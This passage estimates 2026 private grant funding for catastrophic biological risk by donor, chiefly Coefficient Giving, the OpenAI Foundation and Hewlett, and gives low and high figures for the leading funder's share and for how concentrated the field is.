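No one has published a 2026 total for private grants aimed mainly at catastrophic biological risks, including those from AI, but a rough range can be estimated. This range excludes government funding, credits from AI companies, and grants from general health donors such as Gates and Wellcome.

The low estimate of Coefficient Giving's share assumes that Coefficient Giving made no grants after September, that half of the OpenAI Foundation's $130 million went to biology, and that all $20 million of Hewlett's exploratory grants did too. It also allows for generous growth in other donors' giving. The high estimate assumes that Coefficient Giving kept up its pace until December, that the OpenAI Foundation funded only SecureBio, and that the others gave about as much as they did in 2024.

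| Donor | Low estimate of Coefficient Giving's share | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $150 million | $200 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $65 million | $17 million |
| Smaller catastrophic-risk donors | $40 million | $18 million |
| Hewlett and other foundations | $40 million | $5 million |
| **Coefficient Giving's share** | **51%** | **83%** |
| Effective number of funders | 2.9 | 1.4 |

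The effective numbers treat each row as a single donor, so they slightly overstate how concentrated the field is. Coefficient Giving's true share is probably nearer the high estimate, because the low one combines several generous assumptions about other donors. Under either estimate, its share may not have fallen since 2024, when a researcher's rough survey of foundations suggested that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave at least half of such money. Although new donors have arrived since then, its own grants have grown fivefold.

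The main donor's share could rise in 2027 if Anthropic's employees give through its funds. If it directs $200 million that year, the other donors in the table would together have to give more than that to bring its share below half. They gave $145 million in the low estimate and $40 million in the high estimate.
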